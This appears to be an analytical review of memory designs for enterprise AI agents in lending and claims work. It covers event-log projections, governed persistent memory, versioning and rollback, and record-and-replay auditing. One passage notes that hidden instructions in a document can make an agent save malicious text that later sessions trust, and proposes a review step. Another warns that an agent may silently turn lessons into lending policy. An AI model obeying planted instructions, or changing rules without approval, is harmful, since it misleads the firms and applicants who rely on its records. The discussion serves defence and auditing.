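Srinivasan tested the projection against a running summary on five loan applications and five insurance claims. A companion paper, *Four-Axis Decision Alignment for Long-Horizon Enterprise AI Agents* (Srinivasan, 2026), explains that each case began with a decision and the reasons for it, followed by synthetic documents that would lead an expert to that decision, which guarantees that the file contains every fact the decision requires. In one loan case, the agent must recover six figures, including an income of $147,500 and a debt-to-income ratio of 33.4%, and recognise that medical leave explains a gap in employment. In one claims case, it must deny cover for a cracked foundation and cite the right exclusion in the policy.

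Both designs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. The running-summary design processed one event at a time. The three budgets limited memory to one-twentieth, one-fifth or one-half the length of the average case. The smallest budget, 1,338 characters, gave the agent a little over 200 words to record a whole loan file.

The evaluation used four measures of quality. Factual precision is the share of required facts that the agent's output gives exactly, so "about $7,000" would count as a miss. Reasoning coherence is the share of required inferences that a model judged the agent's rationale to support. The other two are the share of correct decisions and the share of outputs that a model acting as auditor found compliant with the relevant notice rules. Each cell below gives the projection first and the running summary second.

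| Measure | Tight (1,338 characters) | Moderate (5,352) | Loose (13,381) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.907 / 0.392 | 0.907 / 0.950 | 0.890 / 0.922 |
| Reasoning coherence | 0.800 / 0.267 | 0.800 / 0.750 | 0.817 / 0.817 |
| Correct decisions | 1.000 / 0.500 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Compliant output | 0.900 / 0.400 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Seconds per decision | 59.8 / 440.3 | 23.0 / 342.6 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
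| Cost per decision | $0.014 / $0.165 | $0.020 / $0.129 | $0.022 / $0.022 |

At the tight budget, the summary lost most of the facts and led to the wrong decision in half the cases. The differences in factual precision and reasoning coherence are too large to attribute to chance, even with only ten cases and after allowing for the dozen comparisons in the table. The difference in correct decisions, ten against five, just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.065). At the looser budgets, no difference in quality was significant, and the summary was slightly ahead on facts. The companion paper's results differ a little. They cover only five cases at the moderate budget and include one non-compliant projection at the loose budget, where the main paper has none.

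Srinivasan attributes the pattern to compounding losses. The summary has to discard something at nearly every step when space is tight, which more space makes unnecessary. The projection discards information only once, with the whole file available, but it still left out roughly one required fact in ten at every budget.

### Time and cost

The abstract says the projection was 7 to 15 times faster, but that leaves out the loose budget, where it took 86.6 seconds and the running summary took 57.4. Srinivasan calls that result anomalous and suggests that most updates did almost nothing when space was plentiful. The software probably skipped many of the rewrites entirely, since fitting 82 to 96 calls into 57.4 seconds would allow only about 0.6 or 0.7 seconds each, hardly enough for a model to write a summary of several thousand characters. If so, a running summary with enough room goes through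 a much shorter chain of rewrites than the argument assumes, and is close to the compaction that Anthropic and OpenAI already sell.

The other timings are also rough. The projection took more than twice as long at the tight budget as at the moderate one, although it had less to write, so traffic on Anthropic's servers may account for part of the measured times. Srinivasan estimated the summary's costs from its running time because the test software did not record them.

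Total running time also differs from how long anyone waits. A summary is built as documents come in, perhaps over several weeks, and is ready when the last one arrives, while the projection only starts then. Few firms are likely to mind either delay. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. The teams they interviewed considered the cost of running a model negligible beside the cost of expert labour, so a saving of 15 cents on a mortgage decision won't sway many lenders.

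The saving also shrinks if the agent consults its memory more than once. At the tight budget, about twelve projections cost as much as one case's worth of summary updates. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) reports a similar crossover between sending a model the full history and keeping a store of extracted facts. With a history of 100,000 tokens, the store became cheaper after about ten questions, even with the provider's 90% discount on recently processed text.

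### A cap for one, a target for the other

The two designs had different length limits. The running summary was capped at the budget, while the projection's instructions gave the budget only as a target. Srinivasan set a separate limit on the projection's response, high enough to accommodate that target. If a projection overran the tight budget, it would have had more room for facts than the summary, but the scores are reported without output lengths, so they don't show whether this happened.

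The evidence on whether projections stay within their budget is mixed. In the replay test, projections of three of the long cases averaged 4,257, 5,867 and 6,019 characters. The paper doesn't give the budget for those runs. If it was the moderate one, two of the three averages exceeded it by about a tenth, and if it was the tight one, all three were more than triple the limit. However, the projection cost $0.014 at the tight budget and $0.020 at the moderate one, which suggests that it did write less when the budget was smaller. It reads the same log at every budget, so most of the variation in cost must come from what it writes and what the deciding model then reads.

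If the projections ran over the character limit by only a tenth, the extra length could not explain the gap between 0.907 and 0.392. A threefold overrun might explain much of it, since the summary scored 0.950 when it had four times the space. Cutting off every projection at exactly 1,338 characters and rescoring the cases would settle the question with little work.

### The missing comparison with the whole file

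A more basic problem is that these cases don't need a compressed memory. They average 6,690 tokens, and the projection call reads each one in full, so the deciding model could have done the same. The companion paper says that work of this kind produces files that exceed the model's context window, but its own test files are far below that limit.

Handing over the whole log would also do better on Srinivasan's own count, because it needs only the decision call and no memory call. It shares the projection's other advantages, since nothing edits the log and there is no shared store. However, only the projection produces a short list of cited facts that a human reviewer can read in a minute. That may justify an extra call, but for easier review rather than better memory.

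Neither of the two papers tests the whole log as a baseline, which has been hard to beat in other studies. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared GPT-5-mini reading full conversations with the same model reading facts from a Mem0 store. With the full conversations, the model scored 92.9% on LoCoMo, against 57.7% with Mem0. On LongMemEval, where histories are about 100,000 tokens long, it scored 82.4% against 49.0%. The gap was only seven points on a third test, about users' personal traits. They ran these tests before Mem0 stopped overwriting its facts. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues also found in *AMA-Bench*, which uses the records of working agents instead of chats, that existing memory systems did worse than models given the long context.

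*ContextRender* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for selection. Its software keeps every tool result in full and chooses what to show the model at each call, so a detail left out at one step can return at the next. On AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, it performed nearly as well as the full history and improved little beyond a quarter of the largest budget tested. On question answering, it roughly matched the full history across the budgets tested. A small budget therefore need not do much harm if the originals are kept. A working agent also needs selection at every step, which a single projection at the end doesn't provide.

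The experiment has no self-editing store either. Srinivasan discusses MemGPT and A-Mem at length but tests only the running summary, arguing that it was the strongest stateful rival. The companion paper reports tests of six designs, including one that fills in a fixed form and scored 0.55 on factual precision over five cases, but none resembles MemGPT. The omission matters because the compounding loss depends on discarding the originals, which MemGPT and A-Mem don't do. In the 2026 version of Mem0, a bad call produces one bad entry, and later calls don't build on it. The argument about the number of calls still applies to these designs, but we can infer little about them from the score of 0.392.

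### Longer files and other limits

The best independent evidence for the compounding loss comes from *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026), which generated logs of services gaining and losing permission to write to a database, then asked models whether a given service could write now. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept a ledger of current permissions and rewrote it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. It had dropped entries that seemed inactive, and only 8 of 80 ledgers still mentioned the service in question. It still had space for more entries, since the final ledgers used on average 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The same model read 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly when shown one at a time, which suggests that the errors came from rewriting the ledger rather than misreading events.

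The same experiments count against both of Srinivasan's designs when logs are longer, because producing a projection also requires a model to read the log. Qwen2.5-14B, given the full log, fell from 83% accuracy after 8 events to 48% after 256. A much larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95% at 256 events and 87% at 1,024. When it read a correct statement of the current permissions instead of the 1,024-event log, it scored 99%. A strong model can probably handle files of 82 to 96 events, but the log of a claim that has been open for three years may be too long for it to read reliably.

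Guo and Guo also found that models retained withdrawals of permission better than reinstatements. On logs of 64 events in which a service lost permission and later regained it, the 14-billion-parameter model refused 11 of the 19 services it should have approved. This should worry lenders, because a loan file has similar sequences, such as a doubt about income that a later document clears up.

The memory that worked best was a table of permissions that changed as events arrived. A model read each event, and a fixed rule in ordinary code updated the table. This scored between 80% and 89% at 256 events, depending on the model that read the table. Searching the full log for relevant lines once the question was known did as well on the same task. So the damage seems to come from letting a model rewrite the record, and a table that code updates can avoid it. But somebody has to write the rule,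 which is easy for permissions or a debt ratio and much harder for judging whether medical leave explains a gap in employment.

Srinivasan acknowledges that a log too long for one call would need intermediate summaries, which bring back some of the chain. The paper is inconsistent about the length at which this happens, giving 100,000 characters in one place, a million characters in another and a million tokens in a third, which is about four million characters at the ratio in these cases. Guo and Guo's results suggest that accuracy could decline well before the input reaches any length limit.

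Srinivasan also acknowledges that the paper tests only one model family, on ten synthetic cases and two kinds of decision. Weaker models might fail at the projection, and stronger ones might summarise well enough to narrow the gap, which is plausible given how much models have improved since Claude Haiku 4.5. The same model also scored reasoning and compliance, and its scores might be biased towards its own style. Srinivasan replies that factual precision and correct decisions don't depend on the judge and moved in the same direction.

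That reply is fair, and the factual result is more reliable because the reasoning scores have a further flaw. In the loan case with the medical leave, Srinivasan reports that the running summary got half marks for reasoning because the judge saw only the first 220 characters of the rationale. A second Claude model later rescored 150 results from the companion study and agreed closely on compliance but less well on reasoning. Those results did not include the projection, so the rescoring doesn't check the comparison made here.

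### The selection rule

Srinivasan's resulting rule of thumb is called Task-Adaptive Memory Selection. A deployment should use the projection if it requires deterministic replay, an audit-ready rationale or tenant isolation, or if the case is more than about ten times as long as the memory budget. Otherwise either design will do.

The first condition would settle the choice for nearly every regulated firm, but it isn't based on the experiment, and it is stricter than what most regulators require. The tenfold threshold is a guess between measurements taken at five and twenty times. The rule also leaves out the option of giving the model the whole file, which most developers would try first for a case of 6,690 tokens.

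### Why firms use retrieval

Srinivasan asks why firms run "overwhelmingly" on retrieval when researchers keep inventing sophisticated memories that perform better. The paper suggests the reason is that retrieval happens to have the four properties: its index doesn't change during a case, each search is independent of the others, and no agent rewrites anything. It cites no source for the claim about what firms use.

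*Measuring Agents in Production* supports part of this case. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. Finance and banking was one of the largest fields represented. Nine of the 20 teams had built elaborate retrieval into their agents, and 16 used fixed workflows instead of open-ended planning. Teams chose simple designs because they could control them. That fits Srinivasan's picture of cautious firms, although nine of 20 is well short of "overwhelmingly". The study's thirteen main findings include no comparison of memory types.

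Developers' own answers fit this argument less well. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. If audit requirements were driving the choice of memory, they would probably rank higher. The categories make this somewhat hard to judge, because "core technical performance" includes scaling, one of the four properties, and reproducibility for audits comes under a separate heading for data and models. Pan and colleagues also warn that a low rank doesn't mean a problem is unimportant or solved. A firm might rank compliance low because its simple design already met the requirements.

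Many firms may have avoided rewritten memory simply because their agents never ran long enough to need it. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. An agent that works for ten steps can usually keep everything in its prompt.

The puzzle also depends on treating two uses of retrieval as one. Firms use it to look things up in policies, manuals and past cases, and Srinivasan agrees that the projection does not replace that use. Retrieval can also serve as the memory of a single case, but the companion paper's results suggest that few lenders would tolerate this. A keyword search over the case file recovered 5% of the required facts and led to the right decision 37% of the time. Srinivasan had predicted that retrieval would beat summaries on facts, but reported the opposite. Most commercial systems search by embeddings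 and would probably do better than keywords, but firms would have noticed if their loan decisions were anywhere near this inaccurate. Retrieval is probably popular more because agents often need to consult a policy manual than because firms want a case remembered that way.

Some vendors expect these firms to want persistent memory. Bhonsle and colleagues present Salesforce's version as a remedy for the limits of stateless agents, although Srinivasan believes statelessness is what enterprises are looking for. Their article is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is evidence of what Salesforce thinks it can sell, but it doesn't show how many banks have bought it.

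## The case for governing memory that changes

Srinivasan's projection starts every case with an empty log. Suppose an underwriter tells the agent on Monday that "base salary" in employers' letters means the monthly income on the form. On Tuesday, with a new applicant, the agent no longer has the correction unless someone has added it to the instructions. Supporters of persistent memory want agents to keep such lessons and would manage the risk by controlling each change to the agent's memory.

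### What a fresh start loses

Salesforce built its memory product to address these losses. Bhonsle and colleagues report that stateless agents ask customers the same questions repeatedly and behave inconsistently between sessions. Corrections also don't last. If an old address exists only in past conversations, there is no record to correct, and software that loads those conversations into the prompt keeps bringing the old address back.

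A lender can get some continuity from its existing customer records, which might already show that a returning borrower once took medical leave. The procedures an agent learns are harder to replace because they often exist nowhere else. They are also riskier. If the agent concludes from a few files that medical leave counts as a gap in employment and stores that as a rule, it will apply the rule to every later applicant, in effect changing the lending policy without anyone's approval.

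### Measured gains and losses

Experience helps agents, but elaborate memory systems often make poor use of it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measured how much agents improved through experience on six tasks. The largest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier attempts left in the prompt, and three of the five largest gains came from systems of this kind. ACE, a dedicated memory system, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. Of the systems that used GPT-5.4, the one that kept a notepad came last.

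An agent that repeatedly rewrites its memory can end up performing worse than it would with no memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 33 tasks that a model could already solve unaided. When the model used a memory condensed from its own experience, its average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 55.1% after one round of updates and to 38.5% after ten. By then it failed 13 of the tasks on all ten attempts. Stronger models that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined. After 400 steps, GLM 5.2 was back at its no-memory level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was below its own.

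Memory matters more when an agent must track facts that change. In one set of results from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a model without memory scored 0.006 and a plain embedding search scored 0.130. Two well-known memory products did about as well as the plain search, with A-Mem at 0.127 and Mem0 at 0.149. The paper's own system, StateMem, had the highest score at 0.233, which is still low.

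Ding and colleagues conclude from studies like these that stored state helps only when someone governs it. The evidence shows that uncontrolled rewriting is dangerous. It is weaker on whether controls would restore the gain, because most of the tests compared memory with no memory rather than governed memory with ungoverned memory.

### Six attributes of a stored item

For Ding and colleagues, a stored item should carry much more than its content. They write it as

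s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

where v is the value, such as "$6,900", and τ is a timestamp. The other six letters stand for attributes that determine how the agent may use the value. In the mortgage file, a lender might fill them in as follows.

| Attribute | What it records | For the corrected income of $6,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (a) | What permits the item to influence an action | The lender's policy of preferring an employer's letter to the applicant's own figure |
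| Scope (c) | Who may use it, for which task and for how long | This applicant's mortgage application |
| Mutability (m) | Whether it can be revised, replaced, left to fade or locked | A newer document may replace it, but nobody may edit it |
| Provenance (p) | Its source and how it was transformed | Event 31, and the model call that read the letter |
| Recoverability (r) | Which decisions it affected, so that someone can repair them | Links to the 43.5% ratio and the refusal |
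| Actionability (k) | Whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment | Evidence |

Most memory systems explicitly store only the value. If a running summary contains "income $6,900", a reader has to guess the other attributes. The requirements for those attributes should be stricter when a memory affects more applications. A wrong income figure affects one application, while a wrong rule about medical leave affects every application after it, so the rule needs stronger authority and should be easier to reverse.

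### Five rules for changing it

Ding and colleagues add five rules that should hold whenever an agent writes, condenses, uses or deletes an item.

Authority monotonicity means that an item may influence an action only while a current permission covers it, and that the permission may narrow but never silently widen again. If the lender accepts employers' letters for 60 days, the $6,900 can't support a decision on day 61 until someone renews the permission. Scope non-expansion applies the same idea to the item's audience, so the agent may not include the figure in a note on typical pay at that employer and then use the note to judge a colleague's application.

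Provenance preservation lets the agent compress an item as long as a reader can still verify it. "Income verified, ratio above limit" is an acceptable summary if it still points to event 31. Deletion propagation requires an erasure to reach every copy. Once the lender's retention duties end and it deletes the $6,900 figure, it must also deal with the summaries, embeddings and saved prompts that contain the figure, and with the ratio calculated from it.

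Under rollback traceability, every action keeps a link to the items that justified it. If the employer writes again to say that its letter was wrong and the income was $7,200 after all, the lender can trace the bad figure to the refusal, and to anything else that relied on that figure, without searching the whole archive.

### What the pilot tested

Ding and colleagues turned these rules into a small test of existing memory designs. They fed each system a series of events with a fault in it, such as a restart that repeated an earlier write, a revoked permission or a request to delete a value. Afterwards they asked neutral questions and scored the answers with fixed code. They counted duties fulfilled separately from leaks avoided, because a system that stores nothing never leaks.

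| System | Duties fulfilled (of 15) | Leak checks passed (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the rules directly | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| All events in the prompt | 7 | 40 |
| Most recent events only | 7 | 40 |
| Embedding search | 7 | 40 |
| Extracted facts, in the style of Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own software | 3 | 36 |

The three systems that stored raw text could meet requirements that depended on recall, such as reporting that a user had deleted a value. They couldn't report which version of a permission was in force, block a task that relied on an old version, show a conflict between two sources or log a rollback. Mem0 did worse because it reduced each structured event to a short fact and lost details such as the permission and the source's trustworthiness. It also returned a deleted billing address.

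Those results concern missing fields more than poor recall. Ding and colleagues did not retest Mem0 with the fields added, and they say someone must do so before drawing stronger conclusions. The reference program was written to apply the rules, so its perfect score shows only that the duties are achievable. The models that read the memories were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A frontier model given the whole transcript might work out that a permission had lapsed.

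### Saving every version

The simplest control is to save a copy at each change. Anthropic does this in the memory stores it hosts for agents, a separate product from the memory tool in which green overwrote blue. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, an agent edits text files in the store, and every edit creates a version that nobody can alter. If green overwrote blue in one of these stores, blue would still be in the history. Each version also identifies who made the change, according to *Memory Versions*.

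A lender would still have to export its version history to meet Regulation B's 25-month retention requirement. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, apart from the most recent ones, and advises customers who need a longer history to export it. The lender must also be careful when deleting stores, because deleting a store makes all its versions unretrievable, as Anthropic's *Memory Stores* warns.

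Version histories show how a text changed, but an auditor also needs to know which version the agent read before it refused a loan. Anthropic's session records include the agent's reads as well as its writes, so a lender that keeps both the version histories and the session records can match each read to a version.

### Retiring a fact by date

Another method is to give each fact a period of validity. Zep, a memory system that Rasmussen and colleagues described in 2025, stores facts from conversations in a graph, with the dates when each one held. If an applicant's pay falls from $7,200 to $6,900 on March 1, Zep marks the old figure as valid until that date and the new one as valid from then on. The old figure stays in the graph, so the system can still retrieve it to answer a question about February. Ding and colleagues consider this better for provenance than summarising.

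The employer's letter in the mortgage file is a harder case because the applicant never earned $7,200. If the software marked that figure as invalid only from the day the letter arrived, the record would wrongly show it as true until then. The lender needs one pair of dates for when a fact was true and another for when the system stored it as true, which database engineers call bitemporal storage. With both pairs, the lender can report the applicant's actual income and also the income in the agent's memory on any given day, which it needs to explain the decision.

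Marking outdated facts seems to help accuracy only a little. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, marking them raised the accuracy of a basic version of StateMem from 0.155 to 0.171.

The remaining difficulty is updating the entries derived from the old fact. When $6,900 replaces $7,200, the stored ratio of 41.7% is wrong too, and so is any note that says "within the limit". Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether memory systems pass such changes on to dependent entries, and Ding and colleagues report a success rate of 3%. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) argues that a store cannot keep an evolving memory correct if it only creates, reads, updates and deletes individual records. On that view, a perfect history of each note is not enough, because the software also has to record which notes depend on which.

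### Approval before a write

Versions and dates help after a bad entry is in the store, whereas an approval step is meant to keep it out. Microsoft's principle is that "memory is useful context, not automatic authority". In the design it recommends, the agent can only nominate a fact. A separate policy layer checks where the fact came from, how sensitive it is, who may use it and how long to keep it, and then accepts, rejects or quarantines it.

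*Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) gives the job to a model. The model proposes short lessons from a finished task, checks each against the evidence, reconciles it with existing entries and makes the fewest changes needed. Its instructions are to skip details specific to one case and not to treat a successful task as proof of every assumption made along the way. The $6,900 would stay out of this memory, while the lesson about "base salary" could go in, with a note of when it applies. That division is sensible for a lender, though a model that misread the evidence the first time may misread it again when checking.

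Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, rely on fixed rules instead. Their software holds each new entry as tentative and runs four checks before accepting it:

1. The agent's stated confidence must be at least 0.6, unless the source is highly trusted.
2. The entry must be valid at the current time.
3. If it conflicts with an existing entry, the more authoritative source wins. Two equally authoritative sources go to a person for review.
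4. It must not depend on anything that someone is withdrawing.

In the mortgage file, the employer's letter would outrank the application form, so $6,900 would replace $7,200. If another agent had started reading the form earlier and tried to save $7,200 after the correction, the software would reject the late entry regardless of its source. The software also blocks irreversible actions while any entry is still tentative, so if the lender classed a refusal notice as irreversible, the agent couldn't send it until the income figure had passed or failed.

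The rules depend on accurate inputs. If the agent misreads $6,900 as $9,600 with high confidence, the wrong figure passes the first check and probably prevails in the third because it comes from the employer's letter.

### Rolling back

Restoring an earlier version of a memory file is easy. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises rollback, which the developer performs by fetching the earlier version and writing it back as a new one. The bad version stays in the history, where an auditor can still see it. But this repairs only one file, so if the agent had already copied the wrong income into a customer profile, the profile would still be wrong.

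Li and colleagues go further by recording which memory entries were derived from which others. When someone withdraws an entry, the software follows those links, cancels the conclusions that depended on it and sets aside the affected summaries for rebuilding. It logs reversible actions for correction and flags irreversible ones. A lender that had already sent a refusal letter, for example, would at least know that it owed the applicant a new decision. The method misses any dependence that the software failed to record.

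Li and colleagues tested this on 90 tasks, of which 60 contained a trap and 30 checked that the software didn't simply block everything. Of the nine methods, only theirs caused no harmful action with any of the five models. It had a clear lead on four models and tied with the best alternative on the strongest model. No existing test covered the failures their software addresses, so they designed the traps around those failures. Other methods might therefore do better on ordinary work.

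Rollback can also cause new errors. An agent restarted from a saved state may repeat earlier requests in slightly different words, and outside systems may treat them as new. A lender could then order the same property valuation twice. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost.

### What three vendors offer

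Each vendor covers a different part of this list. Microsoft describes a design for customers to build rather than a list of product features.

| Control | Anthropic memory stores | Microsoft's design | Salesforce's Agentic Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of changes | A saved version for every change, normally for 30 days | Separate trace records for creating, updating and deleting memories | Records of time and source, with traces of decisions |
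| Validity | Any dates are text that the agent writes | Expiry times, and checks against the system of record | Explicit controls on each record's life cycle |
| Approval | Agents with write access save directly; developers can make a store read-only | A policy layer accepts, rejects or quarantines | Write gates and confidence scores |
| Undoing a change | Write the old version back | Deletion that extends to derived copies | Updates and deletions, with no restore function described |

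A lender using Anthropic's stores could add a review step by making the main store read-only and giving the agent a second store for drafts. A reviewer would then copy approved lessons into the main store. Anthropic warns that hidden instructions in a document can get the agent to save malicious text that later sessions trust, and the review step would also limit that risk.

### The price of control

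Srinivasan's objection about cost and bugs applies to all these controls, and Srinivasan expects both to grow as the memory becomes more complex. In *MemTX*, Li and colleagues report that an automated check of their software found a case in which cancelling an entry failed to trigger the repair of entries that depended on it. After fixing the bug, they searched 5.5 million possible states, a check that a bank's own engineers might not have run, and found no violations.

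Vendors can spread the cost of governing memory over many customers. A bank that uses Anthropic's memory stores gets version histories without building them, and Salesforce limits its running costs by using smaller models for routine checks. The bank still has to pay for longer retention, approval and the tracking of dependent entries, which the vendor has not built.

A log that nobody edits does not avoid these problems either. Ding and colleagues point out that an unchangeable record is good for auditing but makes it hard to honour a request for deletion. Srinivasan's event log would have this problem if a European customer invoked the right to erasure. Anthropic's stores offer a compromise called redaction, which removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when.

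Ding and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that leaving out controls may be a reasonable way to save effort because many agents serve one trusted user and a wrong preference is easy to overwrite. They accept this for disposable memory and insist on controls only where an agent keeps information that has serious consequences. Lending meets that condition if the agent carries lessons from one applicant to the next. If the agent needs only the facts of the current case, the lender can avoid most of these controls by not keeping persistent memory.

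Nobody appears to have measured whether the controls are worth their cost to a regulated firm. Li and colleagues count the extra checks their software makes, but not the engineers' time. Ding and colleagues found no figures for the overhead of governance and no long-term study of a system in use. Srinivasan, whose objection depends on the cost being high, leaves measuring it to future work.

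## The case for recording every model response

Suppose a regulator asks in July why the mortgage agent refused an application in January. A lender that had saved every model response could produce the running summary as it stood after each of the 82 events, with the exact prompt and response behind each version. Some developers argue that an auditor needs nothing more, because the auditor wants to know what happened in January, and rerunning the model would show only what it does in July. On this view, the agent can rewrite its memory any number of times, as long as the software saves every response on arrival.

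*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes the goal as reconstructing "what the agent could have known at a given moment" without reproducing the model's internal workings. It proposes that the software log every passage the agent retrieves and, for every summary, the source texts and the version of the program that condensed them.

### Ledgers and databases

A bookkeeper who finds a wrong entry leaves it in place, posts another that reverses it, and then posts the right one, so the ledger shows the mistake, the correction and both dates. Many databases keep a similar record to recover from crashes. They write each change to a log before applying it to the tables, and after a failure they reapply the logged changes.

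Event sourcing, the pattern behind Srinivasan's projection, extends this to a whole application. The log becomes the main record, and the software computes the current state, or the state on any past date, from the logged events.

Some agent memories follow the bookkeeper's rule directly. *PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a memory for coding agents in which a new decision can name the old one it replaces. The software then leaves the old decision out of the summary the agent reads but keeps it in the log. Malo and Qiu collected 3,228 events this way from 27 of their own projects over six months. The agent or developer has to link the new decision to the old one. If neither does, the summary lists two contradictory decisions as if both were in force.

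### Treating the model's answer as an event

Event sourcing works only if the same events always lead to the same state, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. The remedy is to call the model once, append its answer to the log, and read it from there afterward.

In the notation used earlier, each update step was m_k = U(m_(k-1), e_k), with a model call inside U. Recording splits the step in two:

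r_k = the model's response to m_(k-1) and e_k, obtained once and stored

m_k = A(m_(k-1), r_k)

Here A is ordinary code that applies the response to the memory. For a running summary, A replaces the old text with r_k. For a store of facts, r_k might be an instruction to change the income to $6,900, and A carries it out. Because A contains no model, the stored responses r_1 to r_k determine m_k, and anyone with the log can rebuild the memory at any step.

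The memory itself can then change in complex ways. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent whose confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default, following c_t = c_0 · 2^(-t/h), where h is the half-life. A fact stored with a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. The agent also merges near-duplicate cases and drops weak ones, but in normal operation it never modifies or deletes the underlying records, so a reviewer could work out how much confidence it had in a fact on a given day. Brady ran the agent for 23 days with a single operator, producing 24,035 activity log entries, and offers the result as an illustration rather than proof.

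### ActiveGraph

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this position and describes an open-source system called ActiveGraph. Nakajima starts with the log, whereas most developers build the agent first and add logging later. Everything goes in the log, including the agent's goals, rules, tool calls, model responses and outputs. From the log, the software computes a graph of objects and the relations between them. Small pieces of code called behaviors run when a particular pattern appears in the graph, such as a new research question. They call a model or a tool and append the result to the log. Each event in the log includes its time, the component that produced it and a pointer to the event that triggered it.

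ActiveGraph records and replays a model call in three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the whole request, covering the instructions, the messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the input changes.
2. It sends the request and stores the response in the log under that hash.
3. On replay, the same code runs again and builds the request again. The software hashes it, finds the match and returns the stored response without calling the model.

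Tool calls work the same way, with a hash of the tool's arguments. Identical requests produce the same hash, so if an agent asks the same question twice and gets different answers, the lender also needs each call's position in the sequence.

The code around the model has to behave identically every time, or the rebuilt request won't match the original. Nakajima therefore bars behaviors from reading the clock, drawing random numbers or contacting outside systems except through the logged channels. Nothing checks this when a developer writes the code, so a violation goes unnoticed until someone replays the run.

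### Strict and permissive replay

ActiveGraph has two replay modes, and the choice between them matters in an audit. Suppose the lender reworded its summarising instruction in April, and a reviewer loads January's case in July with the current software. In permissive mode, the default for loading a run, the software sends any request whose hash has no match to the model as a new call. Every summarising request now contains the new wording, so none would match, and the reviewer would get summaries written in July. The software logs them as new events, but a careless reviewer could still mistake them for the originals.

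In strict mode, the software compares the replayed events with the recorded ones and stops with an error at the first difference. The reviewer would learn straight away that the instruction had changed, and would need January's version of the code to continue. A lender that relies on strict replay must therefore archive its software as well as its logs.

Nakajima calls a clean strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible". That is true of the code around the model, but the replay does not test the model itself because it reads the model's answers from storage.

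A reviewer can answer many questions by reading the log, without a replay. For example, the summary after event 31 is logged as plain text, so the reviewer can see whether it lists the income as $7,200 or $6,900. Running the code again also checks that the logged prompt is the one January's software would have built.

Nakajima's demonstration, a small example supplied with the software, researches three companies as possible investments. It generates 671 events from 103 model calls and 48 tool calls in under thirty seconds, and ends with a memo on each company. A reader can trace each claim in the memos to a document and to the model request that produced the claim. Two runs produced byte-for-byte identical logs. But Nakajima had recorded all the responses in advance, so the example tests playback and provides little evidence about live use. The software also replays every run from its first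 event, which would become slow for an agent with a million events.

### Branching a run

A complete log also lets the lender ask what would have happened if something in a run had been different. ActiveGraph can copy a run up to a chosen event, change something, and continue from there, which Nakajima calls a fork. If a run has 200 steps and the change comes at step 150, the software serves the first 149 from storage, so the lender doesn't pay to run them again.

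In the mortgage file, the lender could branch just before event 31, substitute a letter giving an income of $7,100, and run the remaining 52 updates and the decision. Debts would be 42.3% of income, so the agent should approve. For an agent with no fixed threshold, running the file again with altered data is a practical way to explain how far different data would have changed the outcome, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

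Some of the differences between the original and the fork may be due to chance, because every model call after the branch is new and a model can answer differently each time. ActiveGraph lists every difference, and Nakajima attributes them all to the change. The lender should also run several forks in which the letter stays the same. If three out of ten of those end in approval, one approval at $7,100 is only weak evidence that changing the letter changed the outcome.

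### Other systems built on a log

*ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies event sourcing to agents that write software. An agent can't change files or project records directly. It proposes an action in a fixed format, and ordinary code checks the proposal, logs it and carries it out. A verification command then rebuilds the project's status from the log and compares hashes. Dos Santos Filho tried this on a web page, with 9 tasks and 49 events, and on a clinical dashboard, and the hashes matched in both. On the dashboard, four agents had generated 86 events over about 15 hours and finished 31 of 50 tasks by the time of the report. An auditor could use the dashboard's log to establish who finished what and when, but not what any model wrote. The whole log takes up about 15 kilobytes, or roughly 175 bytes per event. Sixty of the events record that an agent claimed or completed a task, and nearly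 all the rest mark a task as ready or a phase as complete.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Amazon, comes closer to a full record. It logs each agent's opening instructions, messages, tool calls and results, and computes the model's input from that log. When a conversation grows too long, a summary replaces older messages in the model's input, but the originals stay in the log. The software resumes, rewinds or forks a conversation by applying the same computation to a different stretch of the log. It also stores each record before starting the action that record authorises, so a crash can't leave an action with no trace. The record is still incomplete because L3M adds short notes to each request to suit the particular model and doesn't log them. An exact reconstruction therefore also needs the notes and software version in use that day. The evaluation measured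 the share of 37 programming tasks that the agents solved (41.7%, against 59.5% for Anthropic's Claude Code) and didn't measure how well replay worked.

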